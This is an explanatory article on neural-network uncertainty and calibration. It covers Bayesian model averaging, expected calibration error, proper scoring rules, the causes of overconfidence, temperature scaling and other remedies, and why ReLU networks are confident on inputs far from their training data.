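# Distributions over neural network parameters, epistemic uncertainty and miscalibration

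## What do epistemic uncertainty and calibration mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training searches for values of those numbers that fit a set of examples. Training ordinarily produces one set of values. A Bayesian neural network instead predicts with a probability distribution over its parameters, and an ensemble predicts with several separately trained networks. Both average predictions across different parameter values, in the hope that the averaged probabilities will reflect the uncertainty that remains after training on a finite dataset. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Although the two ideas often appear together, a model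 can represent epistemic uncertainty well and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse.

### One dataset, many networks

Take a classifier, a network that assigns an input x, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Write θ for all its parameters together, often millions of them. The input passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The last layer outputs K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

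p(y = k | x, θ) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence.

The usual training loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. With the logits above, the NLL is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent computes how the total NLL over the training set changes with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this many times. The initial weights are random, and the order of the examples usually is too, so two runs on the same data end at different values of θ.

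The training data don't force those runs to agree on new inputs. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* that a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules. Modern networks also usually have far more parameters than training examples. Some differences in θ are harmless. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their weights changes θ but leaves the function exactly the same. The settings that matter are the ones that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere.

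Suppose every cat in a training set sits on a sofa and every dog stands on grass. One setting of θ might separate the classes by the shape of the animal and another by the background. Both reach a low NLL on the training set, but they predict different classes for a photograph of a cat on grass, and the training set contains no examples that distinguish them.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

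Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another may be bent but has never been tossed. For either coin, 0.5 is a reasonable probability of heads on the next toss. The uncertainty about the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning that it would remain even if one knew the best possible model, because the outcome itself varies. The second coin also involves epistemic uncertainty, because the right model (the coin's bias) is unknown and tosses would reveal it.

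If both coins now land heads ten times in a row, the probability of heads stays at 0.5 for the fair coin. Someone who started out treating every bias of the second coin as equally likely should now give heads a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92. The initial 0.5 was therefore a settled belief about the fair coin, but a belief about the second coin that ten flips could overturn. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, a 2026 paper, uses a similar example in which a thousand flips leave little doubt about the coin's bias, but the next flip is still just as random.

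Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure about the word as about the coin, but a dictionary would resolve only the doubt about the word. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to bet immediately. It matters when there is another option, such as declining to answer or gathering more data.

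The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that a coin toss is aleatoric only relative to a description that leaves out the physics, since anyone who knew the coin's full physical state in flight could predict its landing better than chance. Similarly, Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so what looked like irreducible noise was due to missing information.

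Whether more data reduce epistemic uncertainty depends on which data one can get. More photographs of cats on sofas and dogs on grass will never settle whether to classify by shape or by background, but one photograph of a cat on grass would. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that, in a case it constructs, uncertainty stays at log 2 (the entropy of a fair coin flip) after any amount of data from the deployment distribution, while a single observation obtained in a different way removes all of it.

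*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) found that researchers use "epistemic" for several quantities that generally differ, including the spread of the parameters and the reduction in predictive uncertainty that unlimited new data would bring. A network can have widely spread parameters but little uncertainty in its predictions, because swapping hidden units along with their weights changes the parameters without changing the predictions. Here, "epistemic uncertainty" means uncertainty about which model is right, and what matters is how it affects predictions.

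### Bayes' rule and the model average

Probability theory has a standard way to represent ignorance about θ. One starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution over parameters chosen before seeing any data. Each setting of θ gives the training labels some probability p(D | θ), the product of the probabilities it puts on the correct answers. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over parameters after the data D have come in:

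p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The denominator p(D) does not depend on θ and only makes the total come to one. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log p(θ | D) = NLL(θ) − log p(θ) + constant

The usual training loss is therefore one of the terms. If the prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, then −log p(θ) is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, up to a constant. Adding this penalty to the loss is called weight decay, and training with it is a search for the single most probable θ. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, describe ordinary training as a crude Bayesian method that replaces the whole posterior with a spike at one point. This approximation loses almost nothing if the data determine θ precisely, but they argue that for modern networks many quite different settings are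 usually still plausible given the data.

The Bayesian prediction uses all of those settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

This is the model average. Nobody can evaluate the integral exactly for a network of realistic size, so in practice one draws M settings θ₁, …, θ_M from the posterior, or from something that approximates it, and averages their outputs:

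p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/M) Σ_m p(y | x, θ_m)

Suppose that, for the cat on grass, the shape rule gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, the background rule gives it 0.05, and the posterior splits evenly between the two rules. The model average is then 0.5. For a cat on a sofa, both rules give 0.95, so the average is also 0.95. A single trained network would have ended up with one rule or the other, so its output for the cat on grass would have been 0.95 or 0.05, highly confident either way. The model average is taken over output probabilities rather than weights. A network whose weights lie halfway between the settings for the two rules might implement neither.

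An average of 0.5 can have different causes. If a photograph is so blurred that no rule could do better than guess, both members might output 0.5, giving the same average as for the cat on grass. The difference is that the members disagree about the cat, and an entropy formula can measure that disagreement.

David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach for neural networks in the 1990s. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) put error bars on a network's parameters and outputs. In a companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (1992), he argued that a classifier's output should come from averaging over the posterior, and reported that a simple approximation to this average "moderated" the outputs of the most probable network and improved its performance. In his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*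 (1994), Neal pointed out that a prior over weights has no obvious connection to what a person knows about the problem, and that integrating over the posterior takes an enormous amount of computation. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Gillis and Trappenberg still call the posterior intractable for all but the simplest networks.

### Measuring calibration

Whether any of this improves a network's probabilities is a question for measurement. Let Ŷ be the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a classifier has perfect calibration if

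P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1

Calibration is useful because it lets people act on a model's probabilities at face value. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) give the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 for carrying it on a dry day and 0.9 for getting caught in the rain without it. If the forecast were the true chance of rain, the best policy would be to carry the umbrella whenever the forecast is 0.1 or more. They prove that this is still the best policy based on the forecast alone as long as the forecast is calibrated, even if it is far from the true chance on particular days. Treating a calibrated forecast as the true chance is likewise the best policy for any other decision and set of losses.

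A finite test set rarely has many predictions with the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

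The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the predictions. For n predictions in bins B₁, …, B_M,

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where acc is the accuracy in the bin and conf the average confidence. Suppose a network makes 50 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 40 are correct, and 50 at confidence 0.6, of which 30 are correct. The first bin has an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.1. The second has an accuracy of 0.6 and no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

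ECE can hide miscalibration when the bins are too wide. Suppose that, in the same example, 35 of the predictions at 0.6 are correct instead of 30. The network is now underconfident by 0.1 in that bin and overconfident by 0.1 in the other, so the ECE is 0.1. If all 100 predictions go into one wide bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE is zero because the two errors cancel.

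Narrow bins can instead make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 25 predictions at confidence 0.8, the observed accuracy in that bin will typically miss 0.8 by about 0.06 by chance. Because ECE takes absolute values, these chance gaps don't cancel across bins. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes ECE as a biased estimate of the true calibration error that depends strongly on the number of bins. Better estimators can help, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that no estimator of the squared version of the error can be reliable without assumptions about the data.

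Gopalan and Hu's survey describes an even stranger case with two equally common inputs, one always labelled 0 and the other always labelled 1. A model that gives label 1 a probability of exactly 0.5 on both is perfectly calibrated. Moving each output 0.001 towards its correct label, to 0.499 and 0.501, raises the ECE from 0 to 0.499, because each output now identifies its label with certainty. Binning hides this jump if the number of equal-width bins is odd, because both outputs fall in the middle bin, but not if the number is even, because a bin boundary then separates them.

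The effect of the number of bins on the ECE varies in practice. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to state its confidence from 0 to 100 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and found that moving from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The stated confidences clustered on a few numbers such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a bin's edge moved many predictions into a different bin. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tried between 20 and 50 bins and found little change in the ECE of most methods and none in the qualitative comparisons. A difference in ECE is probably real if it is large and persists across several choices of binning, but a small difference measured with a single choice is weak evidence of a difference in calibration.

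### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule grades a probability against what actually happened, with lower scores better in the convention used here. The rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability, and strictly proper if no other answer does as well. The NLL is strictly proper. So is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, (p − y)², with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. (With several classes one adds up the squared differences over all of them.) If the true chance is q, the expected Brier score of a forecast p works out as

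(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term is aleatoric, so no forecaster can remove it. The first term is zero only when p = q. For an event with a true chance of 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an average score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.9 has an average score of 0.25. The NLL ranks the two forecasts the same way, at 0.61 and 0.76, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Its penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the correct answer approaches zero.

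ECE is not a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster can exploit that. Suppose half of all days have a 50% chance of rain and the other half a 10% chance, so it rains on 30% of days overall. The table shows three forecasters, with calibration error measured by comparing the forecast probability of rain with how often it rains.

| Forecast on the two kinds of day | Calibration error | Brier score | NLL |
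|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| 0.6 and 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.176 | 0.530 |

The first forecaster outputs the base rate every day. This forecast is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, since it never distinguishes a wet day from a dry one. Its calibration error is the same as that of the second forecast, which is the best anyone could give, and lower than that of the third forecast, which is somewhat too extreme but far more informative. Both proper scores rank the base rate last. However, a poor proper score can result from either badly calibrated probabilities or a noisy problem. Because both kinds of measure have limitations, researchers commonly publish a proper score alongside ECE.

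### Calibration and knowledge of one's ignorance

Calibration is also measured on average, so a network can be calibrated overall but overconfident on the inputs it knows least about. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, all at confidence 0.8, and gets 750 of 900 familiar inputs right and 50 of 100 unfamiliar ones. It is right on 800 of the 1,000, so its ECE is zero, but it is right on only half of the unfamiliar inputs, where a warning would have been most valuable. Gopalan and Hu describe the same danger for a disease predictor that is calibrated over the whole population but miscalibrated for the few patients with a certain medical history. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found a similar problem in real classifiers. Models predicting clinical conditions had a substantially higher calibration error on positive cases than on negative ones, and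 changing the bins did not remove the difference. One remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many subgroups, but someone has to choose the subgroups.

Even calibration in every subgroup would not amount to a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If a bag holds bent coins whose biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss of each coin is perfectly calibrated, because half of those tosses land heads. A forecaster who gives 0.5 for a fair coin is also perfectly calibrated. Only the first forecaster is missing something learnable, the bias of each coin, and no calibration test on first tosses can detect this difference. The example also shows that the Bayesian approach relies on the prior. If the bag held mostly coins that land heads 90% of the time, the same forecaster, reasoning just as correctly from the wrong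 prior, would be badly miscalibrated until some tosses came in.

Wilson and Izmailov call the neglect of epistemic uncertainty "the fundamental reason for miscalibration" in neural networks. Their argument is convincing for the sort of case they have in mind, such as the cat on grass, but the general claim does not follow from the definitions. A forecaster who knows that a coin lands heads 70% of the time but announces 90% is miscalibrated despite having no epistemic uncertainty about the coin's bias. Averaging over possible biases would not help, because the forecaster already knows the correct one.

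## Why are trained networks overconfident on familiar data?

Like the forecaster with the 70% coin, a network trained in the ordinary way often overstates its probabilities, even on familiar data, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training set. The usual training loss, the NLL, is a strictly proper score, so the true probabilities minimize its expected value over new examples. But training minimizes the loss on a fixed set of examples whose labels are already settled. If an ambiguous photograph appears in the training set once, with the label "cat", the probability of "cat" that gives the lowest training loss is 1.

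### How larger logits lower the training loss

With two classes, the prediction depends only on the margin m, the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other. The network gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The network predicts the correct class when the margin is positive. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so gradient descent can always reduce it by increasing the margin further.

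Once every training example has a positive margin, doubling the weights and biases of the last layer doubles all the logits. This lowers the loss on every training example without changing any predicted class. No finite weights therefore minimize the loss, and they keep growing until training ends or a penalty such as weight decay stops the growth.

New examples are different because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose the margin is 2 on the 90% of test examples it classifies correctly and −2 on the other 10%. The table shows the effect of doubling all the logits.

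| | Margin of 2 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| Loss on a correct example | 0.127 | 0.018 |
| Loss on a wrong example | 2.127 | 4.018 |
| Average test loss with 10% errors | 0.327 | 0.418 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The training loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, while the test loss rises from 0.327 to 0.418. The network was slightly underconfident before and is clearly overconfident afterwards. The test loss is lowest at a margin of log 9, or about 2.2, where the network's confidence equals its 90% test accuracy. This optimum can't be detected from the training examples because the network classifies all of them correctly.

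Test loss can rise even while accuracy improves. If the same extra training also cut the errors from 10% to 8%, the test loss at a margin of 4 would be 0.338, still above the original 0.327.

### Depth, width and regularization

Guo and colleagues found this pattern in real networks in 2017. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Test error and test NLL both dropped when they cut the step size of gradient descent tenfold at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The test NLL then rose again while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, which shows that the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choice of class.

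They also varied several features of the networks and measured the ECE on CIFAR-100:

- **Depth and width.** ECE grew substantially as they added layers to a ResNet, or added filters to each layer of a 14-layer one, although the classification error could fall. A larger network can fit the training set more easily, which leaves the growth of the logits as the main way to reduce the loss.
- **Batch normalization.** This technique rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over a batch of examples. It made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated, at both low and high learning rates.
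- **Weight decay.** Stronger weight decay improved the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. Someone who tunes weight decay for accuracy will therefore choose too little of it for calibration.

Guo and colleagues say they "cannot claim causality" for these trends. Batch normalization, for instance, changes how fast a network trains and how much other regularization it needs, so its effect on calibration could be indirect. The training curve is better evidence for the mechanism because the test NLL gets worse within a single run while the test error improves.

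In a more recent experiment on much smaller networks, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained 90 networks of two designs on CIFAR-100. Within each design, they varied the width and kept the depth and training procedure fixed. In a plain convolutional network, ECE rose from 0.013 at 22,000 parameters to 0.110 at 1.2 million, then fell to 0.082 at 4.7 million. In MobileNetV2, a design for phones, it kept rising with width, from 0.016 to 0.072. The good calibration of the smallest networks is what we would expect from the 2017 trend, although the paper, *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, presents it as a departure. The fall in ECE at the largest widths of the plain network does depart from the trend. The paper compares this fall to the way test error sometimes rises and then falls again as networks grow, but does not establish a cause.

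The smallest convolutional network classified 42% of test images correctly. Its calibration makes sense if it also got many training images wrong, because inflating the logits would then raise the training loss as well. The largest network had a training loss of 0.028 but a test error of about 25%.

### Overconfidence without excess capacity

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident even when the model is small and has plenty of data, so spare capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

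Logistic regression is a network with no hidden layers. It computes a score w·x, the weighted sum of d input features, and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). In their setting, the features are independent draws from a standard bell curve, and each label is 1 with probability σ(w*·x), where w* is the true weight vector. The model therefore has exactly the right form. Minimizing the NLL on n examples, without weight decay, gives an estimate ŵ. When n and d are both large and d/n is small, the fitted model is overconfident at every probability above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. (Below 0.5 the same holds for the other class.)

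The cause is the error in ŵ. Suppose the fitted model outputs p, so that its score is s = log(p/(1 − p)). Write ‖w‖ for the length of a vector and θ for the angle between ŵ and w*. The true probability of label 1, averaged over all the inputs for which the model outputs p, is

E[σ(a·s + b·Z)], where a = (‖w*‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ and b = ‖w*‖ sin θ

and Z is a standard normal random variable. The output p fixes how far the input x lies in the direction of ŵ, but x can still vary in all the other directions. Because w* points slightly away from ŵ, that variation changes the true score, and b·Z is the result.

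For example, let w* have length 2 and let the estimation error be a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Then ŵ has length √5, or about 2.24, and points about 27 degrees away from w*. This gives a = 0.8 and b = 0.89. When the model outputs 0.9, its score is 2.2, but the true score averages only 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. The true scores vary around that average, and because the sigmoid flattens out at high scores, a score below the average lowers the probability more than a score equally far above raises it. The average true probability therefore drops to about 0.82.

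The errors in the individual weights can be positive or negative, but together they make the scores too extreme. Some inputs get the highest fitted scores partly because the errors in ŵ happen to align with their features. Bai and colleagues contrast this with the classical analysis, in which d stays fixed as n grows and the calibration error is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The consistent bias appears when the number of weights is large relative to the number of examples.

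In simulations with 100 features, logistic regression was overconfident with 400 to 10,000 examples, and the overconfidence was greater with fewer examples. It was also overconfident in an experiment with 25,000 photographs from five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset related to CIFAR-100.

The proof covers only models without regularization, and a penalty that shortens ŵ will generally reduce the error. Overconfidence also isn't universal. Bai and colleagues construct a replacement for the sigmoid that makes the fitted model underconfident, though in their simulation the effect is slight and occurs only for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.51. The theorem doesn't establish how much of a deep network's overconfidence comes from estimation error, but it does show that removing excess capacity would not be enough to eliminate overconfidence.

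It also gives a precise case in which Wilson and Izmailov's diagnosis holds. The data leave w uncertain, but the fitted model's predictions use ŵ as if it were exact, which makes them overconfident. The growth of logits on a perfectly fitted training set is harder to classify, because early stopping or weight decay can limit it without representing any uncertainty about the weights.

### Temperature scaling

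Since the logits are too large, one can simply shrink them. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The temperature T minimizes the NLL on held-out examples, with the network's weights frozen. Held-out data are essential because on a perfectly fitted training set the best T would be as close to zero as possible, which would make the network even more confident. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. With T = 2, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The largest logit remains the largest, so accuracy doesn't change. In the example with margins of 4 and 10% errors, the best temperature is about 1.8, which lowers confidence to 0.9 and the test loss to 0.325.

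Guo and colleagues compared this correction with several more flexible ones. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier and offset for each class, while matrix scaling lets every corrected logit depend on all the original ones. The table gives some of their ECE results, including those on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Matrix |
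|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 25.5% |
| Wide ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 24.4% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | 2.2% | did not converge |

Matrix scaling has about 10,000 parameters on CIFAR-100 and only 5,000 held-out images to fit them to, so it overfits. Vector scaling can correct each class differently, but the multipliers it learned were nearly equal, which made it almost the same as temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues conclude from this that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". In these networks, most of the error that ECE measures was an error in the scale of the logits that all classes shared, and the relative sizes of the logits were already informative.

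We can't tell why the logits were too large from the fact that a single temperature corrects them. Growth of the logits during training would make them too large by a common factor, but estimation error does this too. In the logistic regression example above, dividing the scores by 1.4 lowers an output of 0.9 to 0.83, close to the true probability of 0.82. It also nearly corrects an output of 0.99, where the true probability is about 0.96.

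Temperature scaling also cannot distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, since two inputs with the same logits receive the same confidence at every temperature. A temperature fitted on familiar data may be wrong for other kinds of data.

More recent networks can be harder to correct. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet and found that temperature scaling had little effect on one of them, the Swin Transformer. Isotonic regression and splines, more flexible corrections that fit a curve from old confidence to new, gave a lower ECE than temperature scaling on all six. Adjusting a single temperature therefore doesn't correct all of the miscalibration in these networks, though it removed most of it in some.

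### Label smoothing, focal loss and mixup

Other methods limit the logits during training. They need no separate correction afterwards, but the practitioner has to choose their strength in advance.

**Label smoothing** lowers the target probability for the correct class from 1 to 1 − ε, then spreads the remaining ε evenly over all K classes, including the correct one. With two classes and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. The loss on a training example is then lowest at a logit margin of log 19, or about 2.9, and rises at larger margins, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit.

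However, ε sets the confidence regardless of the network's actual accuracy. If a network trained on these targets is right on 99% of new examples, a typical confidence of 0.95 is too low. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that ordinary label smoothing also uses one constant for the whole dataset, so a clear photograph gets the same softened target as one that human labellers disagree about. *FedLAS* (2026) is one of several attempts to choose the amount of smoothing separately for each example during training.

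Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tested whether label smoothing does more than lower confidence. They trained copies of an image network with different amounts of smoothing and measured ECE on ImageNet photographs at increasing levels of artificial corruption. Before temperature scaling, the copies with some smoothing were the best calibrated, and the best amount depended on the level of corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the copy trained without smoothing had a slightly lower ECE than the others at every level. In this experiment, smoothing therefore acted like a temperature chosen without fitting it to data. Smoothing can still improve accuracy, which is a separate reason to use it.

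**Focal loss** multiplies the NLL by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct class. If p is the probability of that class, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p

with γ chosen in advance, and γ = 0 gives back the NLL. With γ = 2, the slope that increases the margin is about 24 times weaker than for the NLL at a margin of 2 and about 1,000 times weaker at a margin of 4. There is still no finite optimum on a perfectly fitted training set, but the logits grow much more slowly, and examples that the network still gets wrong have more influence on training.

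Unlike the NLL, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. If the true probability of a class is 0.9 and γ = 2, the expected loss is lowest for a forecast of about 0.69. With unlimited data, focal loss would therefore make a network underconfident. In practice, this bias offsets the overconfidence that comes from overfitting. How well the two cancel depends on γ, the network and the amount of data. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) describes a favourable case on a two-class task, where focal loss with γ = 5 gave much better calibration than the NLL, with an accuracy of 83.4% instead of 83.8%.

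**Mixup** trains a network on pixel-by-pixel weighted averages of two training images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. For a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by log(7/3), or about 0.85. Doubling all the logits would increase this loss, so mixup penalizes the logit growth that ordinary training permits. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* cites an earlier finding that mixup substantially improves calibration.

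But the blends are not natural images, and the blending weights are only a guess at how uncertain a network should be about them. CutMix, a variant that pastes a rectangle of one image into another, sets the label by the rectangle's area, even if the rectangle contains only background. *OA-CutMix* (2026) corrects the labels to reflect the objects that are visible. On DeiT, a transformer network for images, this reduced the average ECE over several datasets from 8.75% to 3.27%. Plain mixup averaged 6.03% on DeiT but 12.18% on ResNets. Training on mixed images doesn't guarantee good calibration, and the accuracy of the mixed labels seems to matter a lot.

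### Are current vision models still overconfident?

By 2021, the link between accuracy and miscalibration had weakened. Minderer and colleagues evaluated 180 image models from 16 families and found that some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, including the non-convolutional Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixers. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. The larger of two ViT models, for example, had a higher ECE than the smaller (0.017 versus 0.010) but a lower error rate (11.8% versus 19.4%). At the same accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets, so size alone could not explain the differences in calibration.

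The amount of pretraining data did not explain the differences between model families either. A BiT model had an ECE of about 0.018 after temperature scaling whether its pretraining set held 1.3 million images or 300 million. Longer training lowered another BiT model's classification error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. The 2017 training curve shows the same trade-off on a larger scale. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the main cause of the differences between families, but their comparison doesn't isolate it. They also found that, among BiT models after temperature scaling, ECE could appear to rise or fall with accuracy depending on the number of bins.

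The networks measured in 2017 were overconfident, but Hekler and colleagues found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older ViT. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, so the newer model was then slightly better calibrated as well as more accurate.

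*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger calibration error in EVA02-Large, a later relative of EVA. Its ECE on ImageNet was 0.262 before temperature scaling and 0.030 afterwards. The paper doesn't state the direction of the error, but it was probably underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 1, so overconfidence alone could produce an ECE of 0.262 only if the model was right on less than 74% of images, and the paper describes the model as state of the art.

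Training methods that soften the targets are a plausible cause of underconfidence. In the 2021 comparison, only one model family was strongly underconfident, and it was the only one trained with label smoothing. Hekler and colleagues list data augmentation, regularization, architecture and pretraining data among the possible explanations for the newer models' underconfidence, but did not run the experiments needed to separate them.

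The ImageNet results also don't always carry over to other familiar data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on four medical image datasets, including breast ultrasound scans and chest X-rays. ConvNeXt and ResNet were better calibrated than ViT and BEiT on all four, although ConvNeXt had been worse calibrated than ViT on ImageNet. In models that combine medical images with text, *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that higher accuracy often went with lower ECE under temperature scaling, but consistently with higher ECE under one of the other calibration methods it tested. Neither accuracy nor architecture is enough to predict whether a network's confidence will be too high or too low, and the only reliable way to find out is to measure its calibration on held-out data from the same task.

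## Why are networks confident about inputs unlike their training data?

Testing a network on held-out data from the same task reveals little about how it behaves on other kinds of input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs also outputs a confidence for a photograph of a truck, or for random pixels. With K classes, a sensible confidence would be close to chance, 1/K, because the training set contains nothing relevant to the answer. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a very common type of network, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes.

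### A ReLU network is linear far from the data

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, t), so for a given input, each hidden unit is either on, passing its value through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. As long as no unit switches, every layer only multiplies and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. Because there are finitely many units, the on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own linear formula.

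Now take an input x and follow the path αx outwards from the origin as α grows. Each region is convex, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The path therefore can't leave a region and come back later, and since the number of regions is finite, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves. In that outermost region, the logit of class k is

z_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

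where the vector v_k and the number a_k no longer change. The class with the largest v_k · x eventually beats all the others, by a margin that grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a margin of 0.5α − 3, for example, the confidence is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.999994 at α = 30.

The theorem requires the vectors v_k in each region to differ, since two classes with the same vector would keep a constant margin between them. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) supports the same conclusion by showing that fully connected ReLU networks with many more parameters than they need, trained by gradient descent, become linear along any direction from the origin.

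Temperature scaling can't prevent the problem, because dividing a growing margin by a fixed number only delays the growth. Declining to answer when confidence is low doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

Unlike ReLU networks, radial basis function networks become uncertain far from their training data. Their logits are built from terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training example x_l. Far from all the examples, these terms approach zero and so do the logits, which brings the confidence close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Hein and colleagues prove this for networks trained with the usual NLL, so the training loss alone can't explain the overconfidence of ReLU networks.

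The theorem does not directly apply to real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and so can't grow without limit. They therefore also measured confidence on noise. The first two columns of numbers in the table show average confidence on test images and on blurred noise with valid pixel values. The last column shows the median factor by which they had to multiply uniform random pixels to reach 99.9% confidence. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and SVHN is a set of house-number photographs.

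| Training set | Test images | Blurred noise | Factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 9.9 |

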